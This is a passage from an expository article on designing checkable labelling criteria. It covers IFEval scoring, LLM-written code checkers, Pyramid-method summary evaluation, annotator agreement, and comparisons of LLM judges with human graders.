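| Detectable format | 6 | Include an exact number of bullet points |
| Combination | 2 | Give two responses separated by six asterisks |
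| Letter case | 3 | Use no capital letters |
| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

Each of the 541 prompts combines an ordinary request with one or more of these instructions. Attaching instructions at random would have produced impossible prompts, such as a request for five paragraphs in under 20 words. Zhou and colleagues therefore used a language model to filter out illogical prompts and rephrase the rest, then checked and edited the results by hand.

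Programs apply rules literally, so IFEval scores every response twice. In *strict* scoring, the program checks the response as the model wrote it. Suppose the instruction is to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake", and the model puts the sentence after "P.S." in bold. The asterisks that mark bold type break the match and cause a false fail, since most people would say that the response followed the instruction.

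*Loose* scoring tries to prevent such cases. The program can remove the asterisks, the first line (which might be "Sure, here it is:") and the last line (which might be "Hope it helps."). It checks all eight combinations of these edits, including no edits, and the response passes if any version does. The bold postscript now passes, but a response that is a few words over a word limit also passes, wrongly, if removing its first line brings it under the limit.

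In November 2023, GPT-4 followed every instruction in 76.9% of prompts under strict scoring and 79.3% under loose scoring. The difference includes both correct responses that strict scoring wrongly failed and incorrect ones that loose scoring wrongly passed, so we can't tell from it which score is more accurate. Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

Loose scoring would ruin a parity criterion. A text of several lines with an odd number of characters would pass as EVEN if removing either the first or the last line took away an odd number of characters. If odd and even lengths are equally likely for both lines, that happens three times out of four. A tolerance that is reasonable for a postscript can make another criterion meaningless, so the author has to choose a tolerance for each criterion.

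### Errors in the checkers

IFEval's creators wrote its checking programs for instructions they knew in advance. In more recent work, language models write checkers for whatever instructions arrive, which introduces new sources of error.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification on Instruction Following of LLMs* (Su, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces VIFBench, a benchmark for testing graders. It contains 820 pairs of an instruction and a response, each labelled for whether the response follows the instruction. Each instruction combines 2 to 10 constraints, and those with eight or more include a requirement that the word count be even or odd. That requirement excludes titles and subsection titles, defined as lines starting with a # sign, so it's clear which text to count. But it doesn't define a word, so the label could depend on whether "well-known" counts as one word or two.

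GPT-4.1, used as an ordinary LLM judge with two examples in its prompt, passed 347 of the 429 responses that broke an instruction and wrongly failed only two that followed their instructions. Su and colleagues observed that it tended to estimate word counts instead of counting the words. Their system, NSVIF, uses a language model to split the instruction into constraints, write a Python program for each one that code can check, and judge tone and topic directly. A logic solver then combines the results.

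| Grader, using GPT-4.1 | False passes | False fails |
|---|---|---|
| Single judge for the whole instruction | 347 | 2 |
| Split into constraints, model judges all of them | 81 | 49 |
| Split into constraints, code where possible | 23 | 18 |

Splitting the instruction produced much of the improvement, before any code had checked the text. Code then removed about two-thirds of the remaining errors. The comparison favours code somewhat, because Su and colleagues used programs to check the counting constraints when they built the benchmark, though a program seems the natural way to count words. NSVIF also used 130 million input tokens with GPT-4.1, compared with 0.8 million for the single judge. Running a checker takes almost no compute, but writing a new one for every response takes much more. A fixed rubric needs only one checker per criterion.

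In all 23 false passes, GPT-4.1 altered the response while handing it to the checker, and the code correctly found that the altered text met the constraints. A pipeline should therefore pass the original file directly to the program, without asking a model to copy it. With GPT-4o, the system sometimes overlooked the instruction to ignore certain lines when counting words, so its code counted those lines too. The much smaller GPT-4o-mini misclassified constraints in 508 of the 820 instructions. It sent questions about topic to code, which then did something like search the text for the word "education". It did worse with NSVIF than as a plain judge.

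Human-written checkers can also be wrong or surprising, just as software tests sometimes reject correct solutions. *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark in which a user adds constraints during a conversation and the final response has to meet them all. In 1,245 of its tasks, programs check every constraint. The programs come from IFBench, a successor to IFEval with less familiar constraints. Frontier models now score close to 100% on IFEval, but the best of the 14 models tested on ComplexIF, Gemini 3.1 Pro, met every constraint in only 48.4% of these tasks, and the average was 25.1%.

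Xu and colleagues kept a task only if a strong model had produced at least one response that passed all the task's checks, so every task was known to be solvable. When they later updated their checkers to match the latest IFBench code, the reference responses to three of the 1,245 tasks stopped passing, although neither the responses nor the instructions had changed. Xu and colleagues kept these tasks and counted them as failures for every model, which makes no practical difference to the scores. But a label from a program depends on the program's version, so anyone rechecking the label later will need to know which version was used. Authors should record the version alongside the labels and, after each update, rerun the checker on stored texts whose verdicts they already know.

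Such stored texts are also the best protection against a checker that is stricter than its instruction. One IFBench checker, for nested bullet points, fails any response that uses an asterisk outside a bullet marker, even to bold a single word. Xu and colleagues left that constraint out but kept another that requires the last word of each sentence to become the first word of the next. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a poem in which one sentence ended with "sea" and the next began with "Sea-light", and the checker failed it. Xu and colleagues regard this as a lapse in the model's control over form, but the result also depends on whether "Sea-light" is one word or two, which the instruction left open.

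A criterion that no response passes might be very hard, or its checker might be broken. In ComplexIF, 31 tasks require a story of 26 sentences that begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the 14 models never succeeded in 369 attempts. The two Gemini models succeeded six times between them, which shows that a response can satisfy the checker.

### Sorting criteria between code and a model

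Most rubrics mix criteria that code can check with criteria that need a reader. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) separates them with a short fixed list. Code checks the *hard* constraints (length, format and keywords), and a language model, preferably one that reasons at length before it answers, judges the *soft* ones (everything else, such as style).

They first tested this division on pairs of responses, asking the grader to pick the one that followed the instruction better. In some pairs the worse response broke only hard constraints, and in others it broke only soft ones.

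| Grader | Hard | Soft | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 60.6% | 13.2% | 48.6% |
| QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, only | 31.5% | 48.1% | 37.4% |
| Code for hard, QwQ-32B for soft | 61.3% | 48.1% | 58.1% |

Many of these figures are below the 50% that guessing would achieve, presumably because a grader that gives both responses the same verdict gets no credit. They are better for comparing graders than for measuring how often each is right about a single constraint. Code was about twice as accurate as the model on hard constraints, but much worse on soft ones. The model was especially poor on keywords and length.

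Peng and colleagues then built a set of about 22,000 instructions, with an average of 6.2 constraints each, for training models. A language model wrote the checkers for the hard constraints, and a manual check found almost no errors. That is a better record than NSVIF's, probably because length, format and keywords are easier to check than whatever a user might ask for. A fixed list of constraint types also avoids GPT-4o-mini's mistake of writing code to judge topic. With a fixed list, though, some criteria that code could check still go to a model. Parity would count as a length constraint, but "each sentence begins with the next letter of the alphabet" might not fit any of the three types.

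In ComplexIF, each criterion is assigned separately to a program or an LLM judge. A second part of the benchmark has 1,471 tasks with yes-or-no rubric items like those in the earlier sections. A language model first labelled the items in the original rubrics as checkable by program or not, and new items of both kinds followed that pattern. The checkable items went to a program if a suitable one existed. Programs check 2,044 of the 10,003 items, and LLM judges check the other 7,959. When Xu and colleagues replaced one judge with another, a model's score on these tasks shifted by 5 to 9 percentage points, entirely because of the items without a program.

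An author sorting criteria by hand could ask whether two programmers, working separately from the wording alone, would write programs that agree on every text. They probably would for "contains the word Leeds", once the author has said whether capital letters matter. For "says that the company closed its Leeds plant", one program might search for "closed" near "Leeds" and the other might also accept "shut", and both would miss "production in the city has ended". If better wording can't make the programs agree, the criterion needs a reader. A keyword search would be only a poor proxy, since it would also accept "the company denied that it had closed its Leeds plant".

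### What a passed check establishes

If the checker is correct, a text that passes has the stated property. That is enough for EVEN, but for most other labels the author wants to know much more. In one IFEval prompt, the question is who built the first artificial ice rink, and the answer must be under 487 words. The sample response gives John Gamgee, London and 1876, but a response with the wrong name would also pass the check, as would 400 words of gibberish.

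Some developers guard against this. *Jais 2* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred language models, follows IFEval in its evaluation but gives a response zero if it is incoherent, repeats itself excessively or is in the wrong language, however many instructions it follows. This rule excludes gibberish, though the Napoleon example would still pass. It also brings back a criterion that is hard to check with code, because someone or something has to judge whether the response is coherent.

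## Counting source key points in a summary

Before a grader can check whether a summary says that profits fell by a third, someone has to decide that the fall in profits belongs on the list of key points. Most methods of labelling summaries by their key points go through the same steps:

1. Extract candidate points, either from the source or from *reference summaries*, which are summaries of the same source that people have written.
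2. Decide which candidates are key.
3. Give each point a weight, unless they all count equally.
4. Match each point against the summary and record whether the summary states it.
5. Compute coverage, with or without the weights.
6. Compare coverage with a threshold to get the label.

The summary example so far starts at step 4, with a finished list of eight equal points. Choices in the earlier steps can change the label even when every grader agrees about what the summary says.

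### The Pyramid method

In the early 2000s, developers of summarisation systems compared their work at the Document Understanding Conference (DUC). Its judges graded each summary against a single reference summary. Software split the reference into units about the length of a clause, and for each unit the judge estimated how much of its meaning the summary expressed, choosing from 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%. In *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), Nenkova and Passonneau objected to both the single reference and the percentages. People write different summaries of the same source, so a score against one reference depends on who wrote that reference. The percentages were also hard to estimate; in an earlier study, people agreed with their own previous judgements only 82% of the time. Under this system, some human summaries scored as low as 0.1, while some machine summaries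 scored 0.5.

In the Pyramid method, annotators look for information that recurs across several reference summaries and write a short label for each piece. Each piece is called a *summary content unit* and serves as a key point. Its weight is the number of references that contain it. In one example, four people summarised news reports about the Lockerbie bombing. All four wrote that two Libyans had been accused of it, so that point has a weight of 4. Three said that the indictment came in 1991, so the date has a weight of 3. One writer used "accused" where the others used "indicted", and the annotators had to recognise that the meaning was the same.

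The pyramid method is named for the shape of its list of points, with the few that every writer included at the top and the many that only one writer included at the bottom. For 100-word summaries, four references gave 34 to 40 distinct points and ten gave about 60. The list therefore keeps growing with more references, but most of the added points have low weights and little effect on the score.

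There are two versions of that score. Let $D$ be the total weight of the points that a summary states. Let $\text{Max}(X)$ be the sum of the $X$ largest weights in the pyramid, which is the most that any summary with $X$ points could earn. Then

$$\text{original score} = \frac{D}{\text{Max}(X_s)} \qquad\qquad \text{modified score} = \frac{D}{\text{Max}(X_a)}$$

Here $X_s$ is the number of points in the summary being graded, including any that appear in no reference and so have a weight of zero, and $X_a$ is the average number of points in a reference. Nenkova and Passonneau introduced the original score in 2004, and *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) defined the modified one. The original score measures how well a summary's content was chosen, given how much content it has, while the modified score measures how much important content it has compared with what a person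 would have included.

### One summary, several scores

Suppose four references on the company whose profits fell yield eight points, with weights of 4, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1 and 1. A summary states only three points, with weights of 4, 3 and 1, so its total weight, $D$, is 8.

The summary covers three of the eight points, so its unweighted coverage is 3/8, or 38%. Those three points have a total weight of 8. The original score divides this by the highest weight any three points could have, 4 + 3 + 3 = 10, which gives 8/10, or 80%. The modified score uses the average number of points in a reference instead. Each reference adds one to the weight of every point it contains, and the weights add up to 17, so the four references average 17/4 = 4.25 points. Rounding to four gives a maximum of 4 + 3 + 3 + 2 = 12 and a score of 8/12, or 67%. An author could also divide by the weight of the whole list,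 which gives 8/17, or 47%.

With a threshold of 50%, the summary passes under both Pyramid scores and fails under both kinds of plain coverage. Nobody has disagreed about its content or about the weights. Three other summaries of the same source show what each formula rewards:

| Formula | The summary above | Only the weight-4 point | All eight points | The summary above plus five points found in no reference |
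|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unweighted coverage | 38% | 13% | 100% | 38% |
| Weighted coverage | 47% | 24% | 100% | 47% |
| Original score | 80% | 100% | 100% | 47% |
| Modified score | 67% | 33% | 142% | 67% |

The original score gives full marks to a summary that makes only one point, if that point has the highest weight. It is therefore a bad basis for a label meaning "covers the source", although it is the only one of the four formulas that penalises padding. The modified score can exceed 100% in theory, but Nenkova and colleagues report that it never does in practice, even for summaries written by people, because writers include some low-weight points before they have used all the high-weight ones.

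The modified score also takes less work, since annotators don't have to divide up the parts of a summary that match nothing in the pyramid. When DUC tried the method in 2005, the modified score was less sensitive to annotators' mistakes, separated the systems better and agreed more closely with other human ratings. It is probably the better choice for a coverage label when there are several references. If an author wrote the list of points directly, there is no average reference length to use, so plain coverage is the natural formula. Either way, the rubric has to include both the formula and the threshold.

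The number of references matters too. Nenkova and Passonneau collected ten summaries for each of three sets of news articles. They compared pairs of summaries using smaller pyramids and checked the results against pyramids built from nine references. They treated two summaries as equally informative if their scores differed by less than 0.06, about how much one summary's score changed when different annotators built the pyramid.

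| References in the pyramid | Wrong comparisons | Reversed order, among pairs that differ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 8% |
| 2 | 26% | 3% |
| 3 | 18% | 1% |
| 4 | 14% | 0% |
| 5 | 10% | 0% |

They recommend four or five references. These figures are for ranking summaries. A label based on a fixed threshold is more sensitive to the choice of references, because a score can change a lot without changing the ranking. One summary of news about Philippine Airlines scored 0.76 against three references and 0.52 against nine. It left out four facts that only a few of the first writers mentioned but many of the later ones did. With a threshold of 0.6, the six extra references would have turned a pass into a fail. The margin of 0.06 also means that a score of 0.67 is not safely above a threshold of 0.65.

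### Who decides what is key

The Pyramid method treats the number of writers who include a fact in their summaries as evidence of its importance, on the assumption that the writers are equally capable. Nobody has to judge importance directly. That is reasonable for news, but how often a point appears doesn't always reflect its importance. If only one writer in four mentions that the company's auditor has resigned, the point gets a weight of 1, even though an investor might care about it more than anything else in the source.

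Most sources don't have four reference summaries, and writing them is slow, so later methods list the key points in other ways. At TREC, a series of evaluations for search systems, assessors grading answers to questions listed *nuggets* of information and marked each one *vital* or *okay*. An answer had to contain the vital nuggets to score well, while an okay nugget brought neither credit nor a penalty. This method relies on one assessor's judgement of importance instead of a count of writers. Nenkova and colleagues point out that the assessors took their nuggets mostly from the systems' own answers, so the number of answers containing a nugget would not show that it mattered.

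RoSE, a summarisation benchmark from 2023, returned to reference summaries but dropped the weights. Its annotators split each reference into *atomic content units*, each a single fact, and marked whether each unit was present in a system's summary. FineSurE, an automatic evaluator from 2024, uses a language model for the matching. It reports *completeness*, the share of key facts that the summary states, and *conciseness*, the share of the summary's sentences that state at least one key fact. Several recent studies use both measures and differ mainly in where they get the key facts.

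The easiest way to get key points is to take them from a reference that already exists. Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026), in *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, studied automatic minutes of meetings and split each set of human-written minutes into facts. Only the facts that the minute-taker recorded count as key. They acknowledge that correct content missing from the reference therefore earns no credit for completeness and counts against conciseness. The Pyramid results suggest that this problem could be large, given how often a single reference led to a wrong comparison.

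Another approach is to decide in advance what kinds of information matter. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, read human-written summaries in several fields and drew up about five to seven categories for each. The categories for news include background, official statements and future implications, while those for conversations about bookings include price and schedule. A language model then extracts candidate facts from the source and discards any that fit no category, and three models vote on the rest. Two specialists preferred the resulting lists 75% of the time over those of an earlier benchmark that used the same criteria for every field.

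*GAVEL* (Dou, Mamut and Xu, 2026) evaluated summaries of civil rights lawsuits with a checklist of 26 items that experts had designed for an earlier study. The items, which include the filing date, the parties and the remedy sought, are the same for every case, and only their values change. Someone who disputes a label can therefore separate the question of whether the filing date belongs on the checklist from the question of whether the summary gives the right date.

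A fixed checklist will miss whatever its designers did not expect. Dou and colleagues found that 78% of the expert summaries contained facts outside the 26 items, with an average of 6.8 such facts per summary. Some were as basic as whether the case was closed. They collect these *residual facts* from the expert summary and score them separately, weighting the score by the share of the expert summary's text that those facts take up, which averages 11%. This covers the omissions, but it requires an expert summary for every case, and the experts at the website that supplied them spend one to four hours on each.

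### Agreement about the list and the matches

Researchers have measured how much people agree on which key points belong on the list and which of them appear in the summary, using kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, both of which correct for chance agreement.

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, provide the main recent figure for agreement on which facts are key. They had Gemini 3 Pro extract candidate facts from 1,800 conversations and then review its own choices. Facts that passed the review went straight onto the list of key facts. Four of the researchers, working in two groups, judged the 4,759 facts that the model had rejected, and added a fact only if they agreed that it was key. Their kappa was 0.60 overall, and ranged from 0.45 for customer service to 0.67 for healthcare.

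This kappa applies only to borderline facts, so agreement on a full list of candidates might well be higher. But the researchers saw the model's reasons for rejecting each fact, which may have increased their agreement. They restored 1,659 of the rejected facts, and the final list has 27,631 key facts, so about 94% went onto it without a person judging them.

The table below gives the figures for each decision separately. Where an LLM judge has two numbers, they are its agreement with each of two human annotators.

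| Decision | Material | Between people | LLM judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building a pyramid | Four news summaries | 0.81 (alpha) | |
| Choosing borderline key facts | Conversations | 0.60 (kappa) | |
| Matching, untrained annotators | 250-word summaries, DUC 2005 | 0.49 to 0.68 (alpha) | |
| Matching | Six kinds of text, two languages | 0.79 (alpha) | |
| Matching (completeness) | Meeting minutes | 0.79 (kappa) | 0.76 and 0.71 |
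| Judging conciseness | Meeting minutes | 0.84 (kappa) | 0.63 and 0.63 |
| Checking facts against the source | Meeting minutes | 0.80 (kappa) | 0.62 and 0.57 |
| Checking facts against the source | Six kinds of text, two languages | 0.58 (alpha) | |

The 0.81 for building a pyramid comes from the method's two inventors, who already knew what they meant by a content unit. The DUC annotators in the third row had no training, worked under time pressure and had to search each summary for between 88 and 171 points, so their lower agreement isn't surprising. They agreed more closely on scores than on individual verdicts. Across the six sets of summaries that two people annotated, the correlation between their modified scores ranged from 0.78 to 0.95.

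This is partly because mistakes cancel out. An annotator who finds two points of weight 2 and another who finds one point of weight 4 add the same amount to $D$. That is good enough for ranking systems but less satisfactory for a checkable label, because two graders can reach the same score while disagreeing about what the summary says.

The 0.79 for six kinds of text comes from Min and colleagues, who gave their annotators a language model's verdict and a brief reason with each point. This speeds up the work, but it may make the annotators look more consistent than they would be on their own.

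In the study of meeting minutes, Sood and colleagues tested an LLM judge, Qwen2.5-72B, on 741 facts. Two people independently relabelled every fact without seeing the judge's verdicts. The judge marked about 79% of facts as supported by the transcript, so the researchers sampled its positive and negative verdicts in roughly equal numbers. Otherwise, a grader who marked every fact as supported would have seemed to agree with the judge.

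The judge agreed with each person on completeness almost as well as the two people agreed with each other, but its agreement was clearly worse on conciseness and on support from the transcript. When the two people agreed and the judge differed, the judge was too generous in 87% to 94% of cases, depending on the task. Sood and colleagues conclude that the judge's scores are upper bounds, but that comparisons between systems remain sound because the judge is equally generous to all of them.

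A label with a threshold does not have that protection. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts a missing point one time in ten and never overlooks a point that is there. A summary that states five of the eight key points should fail the six-point rule, but it will pass if the judge wrongly accepts at least one of the three missing points. If the mistakes are independent, the probability is $1 - 0.9^3$, or about 27%. An author who uses a lenient judge should have a person check the summaries that only just pass.

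Newer judges may do better. Zhou and colleagues collected 1,871 human verdicts on whether a summary stated a key fact, with three graduate students judging each one. They then compared seven language models with the majority view using macro F1, which combines false matches and missed matches in one score and weights "stated" and "not stated" equally. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.958 out of 1, GPT-4o scored 0.935, and all seven models scored above 0.92, so current models seem to be good at matching a short fact against a summary. F1 doesn't correct for chance, so these scores can't be compared directly with the kappas in the table.

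Simple word matching can't replace counting key points. Nenkova and Passonneau ranked summaries by how many words they shared with the reference summaries and compared this ranking with the Pyramid ranking. The average correlation was never above 0.35, however many references they used.

### Half-stated points

Many disagreements about matching arise when a summary states only part of a point, such as "weaker profits" when profits fell by a third. Sood and colleagues covered these cases in their written guidelines. A point counts if the summary states it or directly and unambiguously implies it. Names, numbers and dates must match, so a summary that mentions an agreed budget increase does not capture the point that the increase was 12%. Annotators may not use the transcript or their own knowledge to fill gaps in the summary. Rules like these probably explain some of the high agreement in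 the study, although it had no comparison group without them.

A strict yes-or-no rule scores a near miss the same as an omission. Xu, Wu and Chang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Positional Bias in Multi-Video Summarization with MLLMs*, found this problem when they used a language model to grade video summaries. Where one reference described men changing tyres, summaries that mentioned a pit stop or loose tyres got no credit for that point. For news videos, whose references averaged only 1.2 sentences, they considered yes-or-no verdicts too coarse and instead measured what share of the reference's words appeared in matching phrases. This gives credit for a name or a place, but it also penalises good paraphrases, which is the problem that counting key points instead of words was meant to avoid.

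Dou and colleagues give an item with one value half credit (0.5) if either the model's version or the expert's contains the other. If an item has several values, such as a list of parties, the program matches them one by one. Half credit seems more manageable than DUC's old six-point scale, since a grader only has to recognise that one statement includes the other, not estimate a percentage.

An author can often get the same effect by splitting the point in two and giving each part half the weight. A summary that says "weaker profits" then earns credit for "profits fell" but not for "the fall was a third".

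### Lost connections

Splitting a source into separate facts can also remove the connections between them. If a source says that a factory fire caused profits to fall by a third, the list of key points might include only the fire and the fall. A summary that mentioned both would then match the list even if it left out the causal link or wrongly said that profits fell before the fire. Nenkova and Passonneau knew that their method had this weakness. They treated content units as independent even though some depend on others (the date of an indictment, for example, depends on there having been an indictment), and they left the problem for future work.

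Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VERIFACT*, examined the 451 facts that an existing tool, SAFE, had extracted from two language models' answers to real users' questions. Four annotators found that 12.68% of the facts were incomplete. Half of the incomplete facts had lost a condition. For example, one answer said that the price of gold could fall by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared, and SAFE kept the prediction but dropped the condition. SAFE also missed an average of 1.24 facts per answer that expressed a relation of time or cause. This is a small number compared with the average of 24.5 facts it extracted per answer, but a missing causal relation may be the main point of an explanation.

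Their remedy adds a stage after the text is split into facts. Three language models look for incomplete facts and missing relations. For anything that at least one of them flags, a model either rewrites the incomplete fact with its condition restored or writes a new fact for the missing relation. A single model agreed poorly with the human annotators about which facts were faulty (average kappa 0.33), but the three together caught 89% of the incomplete facts and 85% of the missing relations. False alarms do little harm because rewriting a fact that has no fault usually doesn't introduce one.

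Liu and colleagues report 19.2% fewer incomplete facts than with the best other method they tried, and 37% fewer missing facts after rewriting than before, though many of both remain. They designed the system to check whether answers are true, but an author with only eight key points can do the rewriting by hand. The author looks in the source for words such as "because", "after", "unless" and "if" near each point, and either adds the condition to the point or lists the relation as a separate point.

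### False statements beside true ones

Coverage depends only on the points on the list. A summary that includes all eight has the same coverage whether or not it also includes an invented lawsuit. Under Sood and colleagues' rules, a summary that contradicts a key point has not captured it, but extra detail never lowers completeness, even if it is false.

The usual remedy is a second check, in which the grader splits the summary into facts and looks for each one in the source. The share that the source supports is the summary's *faithfulness*. This can fall while coverage rises, and a rubric based only on coverage would miss the decline. Zhou and colleagues compared two versions of Qwen3-235B, a large language model, one of which reasons at length before it writes. The reasoning version stated 68.9% of the key facts and the other stated 59.8%, but the source supported 93.9% of the facts in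 the reasoning version's summaries, compared with 95.3% for the other.

Faithfulness is harder to check than coverage, for people as well as models. Min and colleagues found that agreement was 0.79 for matching key facts but 0.58 for finding factual errors, even though annotators could read arguments from two language models, one for and one against each sentence. A grader can match a key point by searching a short summary, but may have to search an entire transcript to verify a claim. For the best judge that Zhou and colleagues tested, the average of its accuracy on supported facts and its accuracy on unsupported facts was about 87%.

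How much this matters depends on which errors are common. In the legal summaries that Dou and colleagues studied, omissions were the bigger problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of 12 models, included 55.3% of the checklist information found in the experts' summaries, and 66.6% of the checklist information it included matched theirs. The remaining third isn't necessarily false, because a true detail that the expert left out also counts as a mismatch. For material like this, counting key points catches omissions, the more common error, but someone who relies on a summary in court may consider one invented settlement worse than several omissions.

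### The advantage of length

A copy of the source covers every key point but is useless as a summary. Language models often make a milder version of this mistake by including too much. When Sood and colleagues tested six models on writing minutes of council meetings, GPT-4o's minutes averaged 575 tokens, while the human references averaged 101. Of the six models, GPT-4o produced minutes that overlapped most with the references' content, but they also included the most material that wasn't in the references.

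Several of the methods above partly protect against this. The original Pyramid score falls as a summary adds points from outside the pyramid. TREC gave each answer a length allowance that grew with the number of nuggets it contained, and penalised answers that went over it. One version of the RoSE score penalises summaries longer than the reference.

FineSurE measures conciseness by counting sentences, which makes the measure easy to apply but also easy to get round. A writer can join a trivial detail to a key fact with "and", and the whole sentence will count as useful. Sood and colleagues prevent this by counting facts instead. Their guidelines also give no credit for a fact that restates one already matched to the same part of the reference. However, their judge was much less reliable on conciseness than on completeness, and it again gave too much credit.

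A word limit avoids these difficulties. DUC asked for summaries of 100 words in one year and 250 in another, so every system had the same space and had to choose what to include. A program can check the limit once the author has defined what counts as a word. A limit is the simplest protection for most labelling rubrics, but the author should first check that the required points fit within it. In the summary task, that means writing a version that states six of the eight points clearly and counting its words.

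## Criteria that need judgement, and who should apply them

Guidelines for annotators often include rules such as "keep a professional tone". Neither a program nor a list of key points can determine whether someone has followed that rule, so a person or a language model has to judge. Malreddy, Nigam and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy drops on rules of this kind in *RE-AD*. Their system, from Uber AI Solutions, checks annotators' work while they write conversations to a client's specification.

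RE-AD splits the client's guidelines into individual rules and sorts them into three tiers. Code checks formatting rules, such as "each message has 20 to 150 words". Gemini 3 Flash, a fast language model, checks simple rules, such as "the first message includes a greeting". The larger Gemini 3 Pro checks subjective rules, such as the one about tone, and writes a short reason before it answers pass or fail.

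### A test with planted violations

To test the system, Malreddy and colleagues had a language model write 20 rules (eight formatting, five simple and seven subjective) and conversations that followed all of them. They then planted one violation in each conversation and checked that it broke no other rule. A perfect grader would flag only the planted violation.

*Precision* is the share of flags that are correct, and *recall* is the share of violations that the grader flags. F1 is their harmonic mean, $2PR/(P+R)$, which is low if either is low.

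| Tier | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting (code) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Simple (Gemini 3 Flash) | 0.908 | 0.824 | 0.864 |
| Subjective (Gemini 3 Pro) | 0.402 | 0.876 | 0.551 |

On subjective rules the system found most of the violations, but about six in ten of its flags were false alarms. Most of its verdicts can still be right. Suppose 50 of 100 conversations each contain one subjective violation. With seven subjective rules per conversation, the system gives 700 verdicts, and 50 of those rules are broken. A recall of 0.876 means it finds 44 of them, and a precision of 0.402 then implies about 65 false alarms, or 10% of the 650 rules that the annotators followed. Precision is low partly because violations are rare, and it would probably be higher for real annotators who break several rules at once.

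The reference labels are also less certain for some tiers than others. Labels for the formatting rules came from code, but those for the other two tiers came from a language model. A "false alarm" about professional tone may therefore be two models reading the rule differently, and Malreddy and colleagues found several such borderline cases among the errors. The figure of 0.551 reflects both the grader's mistakes and the vagueness of the rules, and the benchmark can't separate them.

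In a month of real use, annotators accepted and fixed 82% of the errors the system flagged, well above the benchmark's overall precision of 0.62 to 0.67, which varied with the simulated annotator's skill. Changes to the interface and the annotators' growing experience may have contributed, and some annotators may have accepted a suggestion because that was easier than disputing it. The 82% also leaves out violations the system missed. Annotators can ignore the subjective flags, which seems right for a tier with so many false alarms.

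### The choice of grader

When a program can't settle a criterion, the rubric's author has to choose between an expert, a crowd worker and an LLM judge. An expert's verdict is usually closest to the intended label, particularly if the criterion requires specialist knowledge or the expert wrote the rubric. But experts are expensive, so most teams can only afford to have them label a sample. Crowd workers and other non-specialists cost less and can handle criteria that any careful reader could settle. LLM judges cost far less than crowd workers.

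*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough comparison of costs. At RAND, a research organisation, three administrative assistants each scored 47 school essays in about five hours, for $300 per person. GPT-4.1 scored 47 essays in 10 seconds for about 19 cents, and its scores were closer to the experts' by about 3% of the scale. When three research assistants with little training in biology graded answers to 48 biology questions, the model's advantage was only 1.5% and not statistically significant. Three people per task is a very small sample, but even at the rates that crowdwork platforms recommend, people would have cost at least 400 times as much as the model.

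An author who already has many expert verdicts on a fixed set of criteria can also train a small model on them. Rao and Callison-Burch had Gemini 3 Flash grade university students' chemistry answers against 27 yes-or-no criteria. It matched the human graders on 78.0% of verdicts, and on 80.7% after seeing five graded examples. An older and much smaller model, trained on the same set of graded answers, had reached 86.8%. But the trained model would need new training data for new criteria, whereas a general LLM judge only needs a new prompt.

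### A judge and annotators with the same rubric

Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback*, compared an LLM judge, GPT-4o, with human annotators at Airbnb. Both gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether model-written summaries of 522 customer-support cases covered the customer's issue, captured what the support agent had promised to do, and were true to the conversation. The annotators' verdict was the majority of three passes. An expert auditor supplied the reference labels.

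| Criterion | Grader | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's issue | LLM judge | 0.974 | 0.941 | 0.593 | 0.727 |
| | Annotators | 0.959 | 0.654 | 0.630 | 0.642 |
| Agent's promise | LLM judge | 0.965 | 0.389 | 0.583 | 0.467 |
| | Annotators | 0.965 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Truthfulness | LLM judge | 0.935 | 0.410 | 0.727 | 0.525 |
| | Annotators | 0.929 | 0.333 | 0.456 | 0.385 |

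The judge has a higher F1 than the annotators on all three criteria and worked about 15 times faster. But precision and recall here presumably refer to summaries that fail a criterion, and very few did. The published rates imply about 27 failures on the customer's issue, 12 on promises and 22 on truthfulness. The judge found 7 of the 12 missing promises and the annotators found 4, a difference of only three summaries. The 95% confidence interval for the judge's recall on promises runs from about 28% to 85%.

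The accuracy column is even less informative, because a grader who passes everything would be right about promises roughly 97% of the time, slightly more often than either the judge or the annotators. Someone who wants to catch bad summaries should therefore look at recall, which was not high for either the judge or the annotators.

The judge and the annotators had the same criteria but different instructions. The judge's prompt listed things that don't count as a promise, such as an action that the agent completed during the conversation. The annotators' guideline was only to check whether the summary captured all the follow-up steps. Detailed guidelines greatly raised agreement in the hate speech experiment described earlier, so some of the judge's advantage may come from its instructions. The prompt also seems to contain a mistake, an instruction to answer yes if the *summary* mentioned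 no promise. Taken literally, this would pass a summary that left out a promise. Wu and colleagues probably meant the conversation.

### Hard criteria

Many tests of language models, such as HealthBench (2025) for medical questions, now add up an LLM judge's verdicts on single criteria. *RUBRICEVAL* (Pan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that measures how often such verdicts are right. Each of its 3,486 items consists of an instruction, a real model's response and one criterion, and the judge must decide whether the response meets the criterion.

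The labels came mostly from models, in three stages. Four models first judged each response against all its criteria at once, and Pan and colleagues discarded every criterion on which all four agreed. The models then judged the disputed criteria one at a time. If they now agreed, the item went into the EASY set. If they still disagreed, two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, read the four models' reasons and decided. Items on which those two agreed became the HARD set, and Pan and colleagues dropped the rest.

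The scores below are for *balanced accuracy*, the average of a judge's accuracy on met and on unmet criteria, so guessing gives 50%.

| Judge | EASY | HARD |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.4% | 56.0% |
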